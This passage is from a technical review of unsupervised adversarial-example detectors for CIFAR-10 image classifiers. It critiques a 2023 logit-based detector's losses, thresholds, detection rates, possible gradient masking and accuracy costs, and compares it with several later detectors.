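Reverse cross-entropy evens out the wrong-class outputs within each image but does not constrain their common level. If one image has wrong-class logits of 1 and 1 and another has 5 and 5, reverse cross-entropy has nothing to even out in either. The new loss compares all four logits and comes to 1.33, so training pulls the logits of the two images towards the same level. The loss does not set that level, because adding the same number to every wrong-class output leaves the softmax unchanged. Chyou and colleagues chose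 this form because they did not know in advance which value would suit the network.

The loss is the average of two terms, one computed on the false outputs and the other on their negatives. For false outputs of 3, 0 and 0, the first term is 0.996 and the second is 0.619. For −3, 0 and 0, the two values swap, so the average is the same whether an output is unusually high or unusually low by the same amount.

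The second term matters far more in a large batch. Suppose one of 1,152 false outputs is −10 and all the others are 0. The first term pulls that output up with a gradient of only 1/1,152, or about 0.0009. In the negated copy, the output becomes +10 and takes 95% of the softmax, so the second term pulls it up about a thousand times as hard. Without the second term, training would do almost nothing about very low false outputs, and the detector's lower threshold would have to be set far below the typical values.

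### True outputs, one class at a time

Cross-entropy compares the ten logits of one image. The second loss compares one class's logit across all the images in the batch. For "cat", the softmax runs over 128 cat logits, and the target gives each of the $n_t$ actual cats an equal share of $1/n_t$ and the other $n_f$ images nothing. For a class $c$ with logit $z_c(x)$ on image $x$, the loss is

$$\ell_c = -\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{x \in c} \log\left(n_t\,\frac{e^{z_c(x)+b_c}}{\sum_{x' \in c} e^{z_c(x')+b_c} + \sum_{x' \notin c} e^{z_c(x')}}\right), \qquad b_c = \log\frac{n_f}{n_t} - \log 9,$$

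and the total is the average over the classes.

The bias $b_c$ corrects for chance variation in the batch's make-up. In ordinary cross-entropy with ten classes, each true output is compared with nine false ones. If a batch of 128 contains 12 cats, there are 116 other images, or 9.67 per cat, and the bias is 0.07. If it contains only six cats, there are 20.3 other images per cat and the bias is 0.82. If every true output is 3 higher than every false one, cross-entropy gives the correct class a probability of 0.69. The six cats together also get 0.69 with the bias, but they would get only 0.50 without it, so training would push their logits up harder just because the batch contained few cats.

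Chyou and colleagues introduced this loss to help classes that are difficult for the network. Cross-entropy gives those classes lower true outputs and higher false ones, so the detector would mistake many of their clean images for attacks. In the new loss, the logits of a difficult class compete only with one another, which weakens the downward pressure on them, according to the paper.

The class-by-class loss is not enough on its own to train a classifier. Suppose the cat logit is 5 on cats and 0 elsewhere, and the dog logit is 15 on dogs and 10 elsewhere. Each logit separates its own class well, but the network classifies every cat as a dog because 10 is more than 5. The false-output loss prevents this by moving the 0 and the 10 to the same value.

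### Attacked images in a tenth of the batch

With both losses in place, the network still tended to keep one logit high. When an attack lowered the largest one, another rose. The third step therefore adds attacked images, made by running a five-step PGD attack with a budget of 8 on 10% of the batch. The attack's only objective is to lower the true output. For these images, training uses only the false outputs, through the first loss, which penalises any that rose as the true output fell.

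This resembles confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which also teaches a network to respond weakly to attacked images. Chyou and colleagues still classify their method as unsupervised because the detector never learns from examples marked as attacks, the training attack is weaker than the usual ones, and none of the test attacks has the same objective. The label is fair for the detector, but the classifier trains on perturbations from the same kind of search, with the same per-pixel limit as about half of the test attacks. All but one of the other test attacks also limit the change to each pixel, so the tests provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of perturbation, such as changes to a few pixels or to a border.

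Running five attack steps on a tenth of the images increases computation by only about half over ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put an iteration of standard ten-step adversarial training at nine times the computation of an ordinary one.

### The two thresholds

The detector flags an image if its largest logit is below an upper threshold or its smallest logit is below a lower one. Chyou and colleagues set both thresholds from the wrong-class logits on clean test images. The upper threshold is the value that 99% of those logits fall below, and the lower threshold is the smallest of them.

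Suppose the detector flags an image if its largest logit is below 2 or its smallest is below −2. A clean image of a cat with logits of 9 (cat), 0 (dog) and 0 (bird) passes. If an attack lowers only the cat logit, to −1, the largest logit is 0 and the detector flags the image. If the attack produces −4, 3 and 0, the dog logit is high enough, but the detector flags the image because the cat logit is too low. If the attack produces −1, 3 and 0, the image passes both tests and the detector accepts the answer "dog".

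The lower threshold is set at the lowest false output of any clean test image, so in the published figures, turning it on raises the detection rate without adding false positives. If new clean images resemble the test images, the chance that the next one falls below the threshold is about one in 10,000.

### Detection rates on CIFAR-10

All the results come from a ResNet-18 that Chyou and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 60 passes through the data. They compared their detector with five others that also need no examples of attacks. Feature squeezing and MagNet check how much the network's output changes when the input changes. The other three examine features inside the network: DNR (deep neural rejection), SFAD (selective and feature-based detection) and NIC (neural-network invariant checking). The attacks ran for 100 steps. The first row of the table gives false positive rates, and the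 other rows give the share of attacked images that each detector flagged.

| | Feature squeezing | MagNet | DNR | SFAD | NIC | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images flagged | 5.07% | 0.77% | 10.01% | 10.9% | 10.08% | 2.5% |
| FGSM, budget 8 | 29.33% | 0.72% | 32.09% | 67.94% | 43.64% | 100% |
| FGSM, budget 16 | 35.34% | 3.11% | 31.35% | 79.9% | 58.48% | 100% |
| BIM, budget 8 | 8.74% | 0.56% | 4.27% | 18.12% | 99.95% | 93.9% |
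| BIM, budget 16 | 0.34% | 0.69% | 17.07% | 45.35% | 100% | 95.8% |
| PGD, budget 8 | 8.2% | 0.57% | 11.34% | 29.49% | 100% | 95.1% |
| PGD, budget 16 | 0.2% | 0.66% | 25.11% | 52.9% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepFool, no budget | 39.18% | 57.33% | 30.2% | 89.57% | 84.91% | 78.8% |

Against attacks with a budget, the new method detects between 93.9% and 100% of adversarial images, and is the only detector in the table that does well on both FGSM and the iterative attacks. NIC catches nearly every BIM and PGD image but fewer than half of the FGSM images at the smaller budget, and it flags four times as many clean images as the new method. Several other detectors do worse than random flagging. Feature squeezing, for example, flags 5.07% of clean images but only 0.2% of those that PGD changed by up to 16.

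The comparison in the table is less exact than it looks. The detectors run at different false positive rates, so ranking them would require a full ROC curve for each. The figures for the competing detectors also seem to come from a 2022 survey by Aldahdooh and colleagues, whose settings the 2023 experiments followed, so those figures were probably measured on a different network.

SFAD and NIC both detect DeepFool better than the new method when the size of the attack's changes is unlimited, though they flag about four times as many clean images. Chyou and colleagues attribute their lower detection rate to the size of these changes, which reach 255 in some pixels and are easy to see. But an attacker with no limit could replace a photograph of a cat with an ordinary photograph of a dog, which the detector would usually accept. The detection rate of 78.8% therefore depends more on DeepFool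 making no attempt to avoid detection than on the strength of the defence.

BIM and PGD are easier to detect at a budget of 16 than at 8, and PGD is also easier to detect when it runs for longer. At a budget of 8, the detector flags 94.2% of PGD images after ten steps and 95.1% after 100. Chyou and colleagues describe the 100-step attacks as much stronger than usual. They are better at causing errors, but they also push the logits further from their normal range, which helps the detector. An attacker with a budget of 16 can still use a change of only 8, so the detector's worst-case rate at 16 cannot be higher than its worst-case rate at 8.

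### What each part contributes

Chyou and colleagues also tested the method by changing one part at a time. They used 10 attack steps at a budget of 8 and 20 steps at a budget of 16, and the tests included AutoAttack.

| | Cross-entropy for the true outputs | No attacked images in training | Upper threshold only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images flagged | 6.9% | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
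| PGD, budget 8 | 91.8% | 23.5% | 92.1% | 94.2% |
| PGD, budget 16 | 85.1% | not reported | 89.1% | 95.8% |
| DeepFool, budget 8 | 99.5% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| DeepFool, budget 16 | 93.5% | not reported | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| AutoAttack, budget 8 | 79.2% | 99% | 83.2% | 100% |
| AutoAttack, budget 16 | 79.4% | not reported | 71% | 100% |

The class-by-class loss improves detection. When cross-entropy replaces it, the detector flags more clean images and misses more attacks, including about a fifth of those from AutoAttack.

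The second column matters most for the idea of useless features. Both new losses were active in this network, yet the detector missed more than three quarters of the PGD images and practically all of the DeepFool ones. This suggests that constant false outputs on clean images are not enough to remove the features that attackers use. DeepFool stops near the point where two classes tie. In this network the dog logit evidently rose before the cat logit had fallen far, so they tied at a high value and the detector didn't flag the image. The detector caught 99% of AutoAttack's images, but only because the attack drove the true output below the lower threshold.

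Training on attacked images protected the network, but Chyou and colleagues report that the network trained without them was more accurate on clean images, had higher true outputs in its difficult classes and produced no false positives. They write that they do not understand why adding attacked images lowers the true outputs. Work on non-robust features suggests a possible explanation. If training on attacked images makes the network rely less on fragile features that help it recognise dogs, both the dog logit on real dogs and accuracy should fall. On this reading, the attacked images stopped many attacks by weakening features that the classifier could use, whereas the two losses removed features with little harm to accuracy but hardly stopped the attacks. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the network trained without attacked images, so the size of the drop in accuracy is unknown.

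The "upper threshold only" column shows how well the false outputs stay constant, because without the lower threshold an attack escapes detection whenever any logit ends up high. At a budget of 16, 29% of AutoAttack's images escaped. Some of them needed no increase in a false output. About 1% of the false outputs on clean images already lie above the upper threshold, and with nine per image, up to about a tenth of the correctly classified images could have one. On those images, an attacker only has to lower the true output. On the remaining escaped images, nearly a fifth of the total, some false output must have risen past the threshold unless the true output stayed high. The true output is unlikely to have stayed high, because the lower threshold flagged every one of these images, so each had at least one logit below any seen on clean images, most probably the true output.

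The AUROC for the upper threshold alone does not reflect this weakness. When the AutoAttack budget increases from 8 to 16, the AUROC rises from 89.6 to 91.7 (out of 100), while the detection rate at the chosen threshold falls from 83.2% to 71%.

Chyou and colleagues call the lower threshold an engineering method and concede that attackers might avoid it by carefully adjusting the true output. In the three-class example, an attacker would accept a cat logit of −1 instead of −4. If an attacker could do that while keeping the dog logit high, detection at a budget of 16 would be at most 71% instead of 100%.

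### Could gradient masking explain the result?

The main evidence that the final network resists attacks on its false outputs is a histogram showing that they barely move when PGD tries to raise them directly. This is the closest the paper comes to an attack designed for its own defence. The test is sensible, but it had already given a misleading result at an earlier stage of the same work. When the network was trained with the two losses but no attacked images, raising a false output directly became much harder, yet other outputs rose readily when the attack pushed the largest one down. Perturbations that raise a false output therefore existed, but the direct attack had trouble finding them, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

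A small example shows how it can happen. Let $s$ measure the dog features in a picture, with $s = 0$ for a clean cat and $s = 10$ for a clean dog, and let the network compute

$$z_{\text{dog}} = 2\max(0,\, s-5), \qquad z_{\text{cat}} = 2\max(0,\, 5-s).$$

The attacker can raise $s$ to at most 8. At the clean cat image, the dog logit is 0 and flat, so an attack that follows its gradient has no direction to move in. The cat logit has a slope of −2, so an attack that lowers it increases $s$. With steps of 2, this attack reaches $s = 6$, where the dog logit is 2 and the cat logit is 0. The dog logit also has a slope there, so an attacker who switches to raising it can get it to 6. A loss that holds the wrong-class outputs constant on clean images encourages this kind of flatness around those images.

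Training on attacked images penalises the increases that one particular attack finds. The network may respond by relying on features that are hard to imitate, or it may become flat or irregular along the path that this attack takes. Adversarial training with a single-step attack is known to fail in the second way. In this failure, called *catastrophic overfitting*, clean accuracy stays high while accuracy under stronger attacks drops to almost zero. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), CIFAR-10 networks trained with FGSM at a budget of 10 had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. The five-step attack in the 2023 method carries less of this risk, but the failure is still a reason to test the final network with attacks other than the one used in training.

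AutoAttack does not meet that need, because none of its components looks for a perturbation that produces a wrong answer together with a high largest logit and a normal smallest one. Whether such a perturbation exists is the relevant question here, since the classifier does give wrong answers under attack, and Chyou and colleagues accept that preventing them is still impossible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that masked gradients are unlikely to inflate accuracy under AutoAttack because its Square Attack component works without gradients, but this argument is only about accuracy.

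A suitable attack would pick a wrong class $t$ and solve

$$\max_{\delta}\; z_t(x+\delta) \quad \text{while} \quad \min_k z_k(x+\delta) \ge \tau_{\min},$$

where $\tau_{\min}$ is the lower threshold, and count a success when class $t$ has the highest logit and passes the upper threshold. The attacker could start from an image on which the true output is already low, as in the example, try each wrong class in turn, and repeat the search without gradients. Chyou and colleagues report no such attack. The evidence is therefore compatible with real resistance, with masking, or with some of each.

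### One network and one test set

Chyou and colleagues tested only one dataset and one network design, and they do not report how results vary between training runs. Adapting the method to 100 or 1,000 classes would not be straightforward, because the upper threshold allows 1% of false outputs to exceed it. With 100 classes, each image has 99 false outputs, so a clean image would have about one above the threshold on average, and an attacker would often only need to lower the true output.

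They also set the thresholds on the same test images they used to measure false positives. This probably matters little for the false positive rate, because tens of thousands of false outputs determine the 99% point quite precisely. It would matter more if they had used the test results to choose other settings, such as the 10% share of attacked images, and the paper does not mention a separate validation set. *PASA* (2024), a paper on unsupervised detection, uses a more careful procedure, setting each detector's threshold before testing and then checking how far the false positive rate on the test images differs from the intended rate.

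The detection and false positive rates count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Chyou and colleagues exclude misclassified images because these tend to have a low largest logit even without an attack. The detector would therefore flag more than 2.5% of all clean images, although it is reasonable to reject an image that the network would misclassify.

The paper's conclusion claims that the method has "no accuracy trade-off for the original classification task". The appendix reports that accuracy stays almost the same, at around 86%, but doesn't give the figure for ordinary training. Elsewhere, the paper says that too many attacked images lower accuracy and that leaving them out raises it, which is a trade-off.

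### Checking the claim against classifiers

Tramèr's theorem, which turns a detector into a slow classifier that is equally robust at half the budget, offers a way to judge the results without running a new attack. The network classifies 86% of clean images correctly, the detector accepts 97.5% of those, and at a budget of 8 it flags 95.1% of them after a PGD attack. Multiplying gives

$$0.86 \times 0.975 \times 0.951 \approx 0.80.$$

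If PGD were the worst possible attack, a classifier with 80% robust accuracy at a budget of 4 would have to exist. The multiplication assumes that false alarms and missed attacks are independent, but the result would still round to 80% even if they never occurred on the same image. Using BIM's detection rate of 93.9% instead gives 79%.

In 2021, the best classifier Tramèr knew of that was trained without outside data had about 79% robust accuracy at a budget of 4. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8, so the current record at 4 is less clear, but it is very likely above 80%. On the leaderboard, comparable models from the group behind the 79% result have about 64%, and the current leader, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 73.71%. The claim at a budget of 8 is no longer remarkable compared with the best classifiers of any size.

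The comparison is less favourable when training data is considered. Tramèr's construction needs no data beyond what the detector used, so the implied classifier would come from a ResNet-18 and the standard 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The leading model is a far larger network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images. Adversarial training that uses less compute gives much lower figures. At a budget of 4, *SORA* (2026) reports 66.86% under ten-step PGD, and the best method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reaches 62.12% under AutoAttack with a larger network than ResNet-18.

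The results at a budget of 16 allow a stricter check. The lowest detection rate there is BIM's 95.8%, which gives 80% again, now for a classifier at a budget of 8. Since an attacker with a budget of 16 can also use the BIM images made at 8, the figure should be 79%. No known classifier reaches either:

| Classifier at a budget of 8 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the 2023 detection rates | 86% or less | about 79% |
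| Large vision transformer, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best ResNet-18 type on RobustBench, with 100 million synthetic images | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| Best ResNet-18 type on RobustBench without extra images | 85.71% | 52.48% |

The transformer comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). Bunzel's survey lists 75.28% for another model, but that figure is no longer a record because, according to RobustBench, a more suitable attack lowers it to 73.10%.

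A robust accuracy of 79% is possible in principle. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy at a budget of 8 would level off near 90%. Three team members then tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the leading model. Assuming people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy came to 90.46%. Many of the images they got wrong no longer clearly showed the original object. But the team estimated that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than $10^{21}$ for their record model.

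The attacks in the 2023 tests were probably far from the worst possible, since none of them tried to evade the detector. It is much less likely that a ResNet-18 with a tenth of its batch under attack has overtaken all of that work. The reported detection rates are good, but they only describe how the detector performs against attackers who do not know about it.

### Replications and later detectors

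No one seems to have independently replicated the method or published an attack on it, so its worst-case detection rate remains unmeasured. Testing it would take little effort because the code is public and the attack described above is simple.

Later work on unsupervised detection has mostly left the classifier's training loss unchanged. *PASA* measures how much changes in the input affect the network's prediction and its attributions, which are estimates of how much each pixel contributed. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) attaches small auxiliary networks to the classifier's hidden layers and trains them, without attacked images, to make clean and attacked inputs easier to separate. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) combines the outputs of a series of intermediate models with those of the final one. Against three attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, it reports detection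 rates of at least 98% while rejecting 1% of clean images. It compares its method with NIC and one other unsupervised detector, but not with the 2023 method.

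## What detection costs in accuracy on clean images

Chyou and colleagues list the "trade-off for accuracy" among the burdens of earlier detectors that their method removes. Whether it does so depends on which lost answers one counts. A detection method can reduce the number of clean images that a system answers correctly in three ways:

- The new loss may produce a classifier that makes more mistakes than one trained with cross-entropy.
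- Attacked images in the training data may make the classifier rely less on fragile features that help it recognise clean images.
- The detector may reject clean images that the classifier had got right.

Let $A_0$ be the clean accuracy of a network trained with cross-entropy, $A_1$ its accuracy with the new loss on clean images only, and $A_2$ its accuracy once attacked images join the training data. If the detector flags a share $f$ of the correctly classified clean images, system clean accuracy is $A_2(1-f)$, and the total cost is

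$$A_0 - A_2(1-f) = (A_0 - A_1) + (A_1 - A_2) + A_2 f.$$

Suppose the three accuracies are 94%, 93% and 88%, and the detector flags 5% of correctly classified images. Accuracy falls by 1 point, then by 5, and the detector removes another 4.4, so the system answers 83.6% of clean images correctly. A paper that compared only 93% with 94% could report almost no trade-off, and one that gave only the false positive rate could report a 5% reduction. Both statements would be true, but neither would show the full drop of 10.4 points.

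### Clean accuracy under the three losses

The next table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for reverse cross-entropy (RCE), guided complement entropy (GCE) and the 2023 loss, with the detector switched off.

| Loss | Network | Cross-entropy | New loss | Change in points | Attacked images in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCE | ResNet-32 | 92.87% | 92.98% | +0.11 | none |
| RCE | ResNet-56 | 93.51% | 93.40% | −0.11 | none |
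| GCE, α = 1/5 | ResNet-56 | 92.01% | 93.09% | +1.08 | none |
| GCE, α = 1/3 | ResNet-56 | 92.01% | 92.82% | +0.81 | none |
| GCE, α = 1/2 | ResNet-56 | 92.01% | 90.82% | −1.19 | none |
| 2023 loss | ResNet-18 | not reported | about 86% | unknown | 10% of each batch |

For RCE and GCE, the table shows only the drop in clean accuracy from changing the loss, which is close to zero on CIFAR-10 with a suitable setting. GCE has no detector, so it causes no false alarms. RCE needs a detector, but its published detection results are AUROC scores, which don't specify a threshold. If a user set the threshold to reject 5% of clean images, the ResNet-32 system's clean accuracy could fall from 92.98% to as low as 87.98%, so the choice of threshold could matter about 45 times as much as the choice of loss.

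The published figures for the 2023 method show only the part of the accuracy loss that comes from false alarms. With 86% accuracy and a 2.5% false positive rate, false alarms lower the system's clean accuracy by 2.15 points, to about 83.9%. The network trained without attacked images produced no false alarms, so some of these come from including attacked images in training.

### What to compare 86% with

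Checking Chyou and colleagues' claim that accuracy stays almost the same requires a cross-entropy result for the same ResNet-18. Figures from other papers vary too much to substitute for it. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 78.59% accuracy in the experiments on the Gaussian simplex loss, 92.19% in those on IB-RAR and 95.32% in those on HBaR. After counting its false alarms, the 2023 system would appear to be five points more accurate than the lowest of these and more than eleven points less accurate than the highest.

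A useful cross-entropy baseline would have the same network design, image augmentation (such as random cropping and flipping) and 60 passes through the data, but a learning rate chosen for cross-entropy, since a setting that suits one loss may suit another badly. If this baseline also reached 86%, the new loss would not lower accuracy under that recipe. A user who could reach 95% with cross-entropy and a better recipe would still want to know whether the same changes improve the new loss's accuracy as much. Repeated training runs would also help, because the sampling error on 10,000 test images is already about 0.35 percentage points at this accuracy.

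The missing baseline matters because the best ResNet-18-type network on RobustBench trained without extra images has nearly the same clean accuracy as the 2023 network, and also classifies about half of attacked images correctly without rejecting any. If ordinary training would have given the 2023 network about 95% clean accuracy, the method lowered clean accuracy about as much as full adversarial training does.

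### Detectors that leave the classifier alone

A detector added to a finished network avoids the first two drawbacks, so it harms performance on clean images only through false alarms. *A Few Large Shifts* describes such a detector, based on the observation that an attack's effect on the hidden layers often grows sharply at one or a few layers, while harmless changes such as cropping rarely do this. Small added networks reconstruct earlier layers from the last hidden layer, and the detector treats large reconstruction errors as suspicious. A second score measures how much the network's answer changes when the detector transforms the image slightly. Both parts need only clean images for training.

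The classifier, a ResNet-110, is 92.49% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. At a false positive rate of 5%, the system accepts and correctly classifies 88.70% of clean images, a loss of 3.79 points. The loss is less than 5 points because the classifier had misclassified some of the rejected images. If the detector rejected exactly 5% of clean images, it rejected about 4% of the correctly classified ones and 16% of the misclassified ones.

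The table below shows how detection lowers accuracy on clean images more as the false positive rate rises. The last two columns give the share of attacked images that the system either classifies correctly or flags, at a budget of 8/255. The adaptive attack is designed to cause a wrong answer and lower the suspicion score at the same time, and its column covers only images that the classifier got right before the attack.

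| False positive rate | System clean accuracy | PGD, oblivious | PGD, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.70% | 99.27% | 20.72% |
| 10% | 84.73% | 99.68% | 25.96% |
| 25% | 71.71% | 99.92% | 44.48% |
| 50% | 48.70% | 99.95% | 68.53% |

Protecting against an attacker who ignores the detector lowers accuracy on clean images by less than four points. If the attacker knows about the detector, the system has to reject half of all clean images to stop about two thirds of the attacks. That is only somewhat better than flagging half of all images at random, which would stop half of the attacks. At a 5% false positive rate, the results against this attacker range from 20.72% to 23.39%, depending on how heavily the attack weights the suspicion score.

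Adding the same detector to an adversarially trained classifier raises the figure for adaptive attacks to more than 93% at a false positive rate of 5%. However, this brings back the drawbacks of training on attacked images. The results for the combination also leave out accuracy on clean images, so readers cannot tell how much the extra protection lowers it.

The false positive rate holds only for images like those used to set the threshold. With 5,000 clean images, the detector's threshold is the 4,751st lowest suspicion score. The score of a new image of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 possible ranks, and 250 of those are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. In a test on another 5,000 images, the rate was 5.58%. When only 100 images were used to set the threshold, the rate varied much more, with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

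When the clean test images were slightly brighter or had different contrast, the false positive rate stayed near 5%. The rate rose to 35.00% when the images contained strong random noise and to 78.78% when they were coarsely pixelated. Setting a new threshold on images with the same defect brought it back to about 5%. But letting the pixelated images through requires a higher threshold, which can also let more attacks through.

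*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the ordinary classifier, but its system classifies every image instead of rejecting some. The system compares an image's features at several layers with the average features of each class, and treats the image as attacked if the similarity is too low. It then reclassifies that image by a majority vote across the middle layers, because an attacked picture of a cat often still resembles other cats there. A false alarm therefore lowers accuracy only when the vote changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

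| Network and method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, ordinary training | 92.03% | 4.91% |
| ResNet-20, adversarial training | 77.64% | 52.94% |
| ResNet-20, feature paths | 82.77% | 44.17% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 92.24% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 78.48% | 50.74% |
| ResNet-18, feature paths | 80.01% | 46.1% |

On the ResNet-20, feature paths lower clean accuracy by 9.26 points. Images that pass the detector keep their original predictions, so the detector must have flagged at least 9.26% of the clean images. On the ResNet-18, it must have flagged at least 12.23%. Sun and colleagues call the result an acceptable trade-off, and on the ResNet-20 the system's clean accuracy is five points higher than that of adversarial training.

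The accuracy under attack is less comparable. The attack, 20-step PGD at 8/255, targeted the network's final output, but the system takes its answers for flagged images from the middle layers. An adaptive attack would target those layers too, but Sun and colleagues report none. They also used attacked images to choose the threshold and the voting layers, although they describe the method as needing no prior information about attacks.

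### A loss meant to reduce false alarms

In *KoALA*, Li and Shoukry (2025) change the training to make a detector usable. They replace the classifier's last layer with a comparison between the image's features and the average features of each class, called a prototype. They measure the distance in two ways. One is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and the other, which they call L0, counts the features that differ from the prototype by more than a set fraction of the average difference. If the nearest prototype is "cat" by one measure and "dog" by the other, the system rejects the image.

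On an ordinary ResNet-18, the two measures disagreed on nearly every image, and the system answered only 5.26% of clean images correctly. Li and Shoukry fine-tuned the network on clean images with a loss that pulls each image towards its own prototype and away from the others under both measures. This raised the system's clean accuracy to 74.48%. The loss helped here mainly by reducing false alarms, which the classifier's accuracy alone would not show.

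Li and Shoukry also tried adding a third measure, cosine similarity, to the loss and the detector. At a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, this raised detection of PGD images from 64.28% to 65.28%, and detection of FGSM and Carlini-Wagner images by about the same amount. Clean accuracy fell by more, from 85.04% to 79.66%.

In the same paper, adding the cosine term lowers the share of PGD images that the system either flags or classifies correctly from 81% to 55%. Without the term, the network correctly classifies many of the attacked images that it does not flag. Adding the term produces slightly more flags, but the number of these correct answers falls by more. The detection rate does not measure this loss or the loss of accuracy on clean images.

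The loss of accuracy on clean images is also uncertain, because Li and Shoukry report three different clean accuracies for the version with two measures: 94.78%, 85.04% and 74.48%. The original ResNet-18 reached 95.16%, so fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.4, 10 or 21 points. The highest figure agrees with a separate count in which the system accepted and correctly classified 4,740 of 5,000 clean images. In the table with the 94.78% figure, the version with the cosine term reaches 94.48%, so adding that term lowers accuracy by only a further 0.3 points. Li and Shoukry use this table to argue that fine-tuning does not harm the classifier, but they do not explain why their other tables show much lower accuracies.

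In the comparison of detection rates, a variant called KoALA+ improved both clean accuracy, to 87.00%, and detection of PGD images, to 71.26%. It adds a few features that encode each class as a fixed pattern of zeros and ones, which moves the prototypes farther apart. Better detection therefore doesn't always lower clean accuracy. However, all these detection rates come from standard attacks, and an adaptive attacker would look for a change that moves the image towards the same wrong prototype under both measures.

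### The price of attacked training images

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 14 points on both of Sun and colleagues' networks. Larger networks pretrained on other images can also lose clean accuracy. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and adversarially fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. It reached 85.04% accuracy on clean images and 43.60% under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

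They suspected that some of the lost accuracy comes from changing weights that matter little for robustness. In their experiments, 5% of the weights received 67.7% of the gradient during adversarial training, so they updated only about 5% of the weights and froze the rest. On the same transformer, this gave 3.04 points more clean accuracy and 2.83 points more accuracy under PGD than LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights.

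Freezing most weights may reduce the loss of clean accuracy, but another of their tests suggests that it cannot prevent it entirely. Setting the 5% of weights with the largest gradients to zero lowered accuracy under attack from 43.60% to 3.70%, and clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. Zeroing a random 5% lowered clean accuracy only to 81.83%. The weights that matter most for robustness are therefore also important for recognising clean images, so training that changes them can affect both robustness and clean accuracy.

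Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, designed a loss that tries to limit this cost while also training a detector. Their detector looks for out-of-distribution images, which do not belong to any of the classifier's classes, such as a handwritten digit shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. It does not look for attacked images as such, but it has to keep working when an attacker alters either kind of image. With $f(x)$ for the output probabilities and $U$ for equal probabilities, the loss for a familiar image $x$ of class $y$ is

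$$\ell_{\text{in}} = \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big) + \gamma\, \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+2\delta), \tilde y\big),$$

and for an unfamiliar training image $u$ it is

$$\ell_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(u), U\big) + \beta \max_{\delta} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(u), f(u+\delta)\big).$$

The total loss is the average of $\ell_{\text{in}}$ plus $\eta$ times the average of $\ell_{\text{out}}$. The first terms of $\ell_{\text{in}}$ and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ train the network to be confident on familiar images and uncertain on unfamiliar ones, respectively. The terms with $\beta$ come from TRADES.

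The term with $\gamma$ is the helper loss, from earlier work by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli. Suppose a perturbation $\delta$ makes an ordinary network classify a picture of a cat as a dog. The $\beta$ term trains the new network to make the same prediction for the perturbed picture as for the original. The helper term trains it to predict "dog" when the perturbation is twice as large. Without the helper term, adversarial training tends to push the boundary between cats and dogs farther from the cats than the perturbation budget requires, so the network classifies real dogs near the boundary as cats.

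Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested HALO with adaptive attacks that directly raised or lowered the detector's score. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the unfamiliar images, HALO's AUROC (out of 100) was 83.44 without an attack and 48.85, slightly worse than guessing, when the attacker altered both familiar and unfamiliar images. A network trained with unfamiliar images but no attacks scored 90.63 without an attack and 0.01 with one. Robustness therefore lowered AUROC on clean images by about seven points. A higher $\eta$ improved detection but slightly lowered the classifier's accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

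One attack alters familiar images so that the detector rejects them. It lowered HALO's AUROC to 66.86 on the CIFAR-100 test. A false positive rate measured on unaltered images does not count the false alarms that such an attack causes.

### When attacks are rare

How much false alarms matter also depends on how often attacks occur. If 10 of 10,000 images are attacks, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and has the 2023 method's false positive rate of 2.5% will flag nine or ten attacks and about 250 harmless images. Fewer than 4% of its alarms are real. A person checking every flagged image would look at about 26 harmless ones for each attack. If the system instead refuses to classify flagged images, the detector is worth using only if preventing one successful attack matters more than classifying about 26 harmless images.

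For every 20,000 images here, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would catch only one more attack, whereas halving the false positive rate would avoid about 250 false alarms.

In the FGSM results from *A Few Large Shifts*, adding a detector with a 1% false positive rate lowers accuracy on clean images from 92.49% to 91.77%. It raises the share of attacked images handled safely, meaning flagged or classified correctly, from 25.75% to 71.43%. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, overall accuracy is 91.75% with the detector and 92.42% without it. The detector raises overall accuracy only if more than about 1.5% of images are attacks, or more than about 6% at a false positive rate of 5%.

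These break-even points count a refused clean image and a successful attack as equally bad, which few users would. They also assume that the attacker ignores the detector. With the adaptive attack and a false positive rate of 5%, the same system would handle about two of the 10 attacks safely and flag about 500 clean images.
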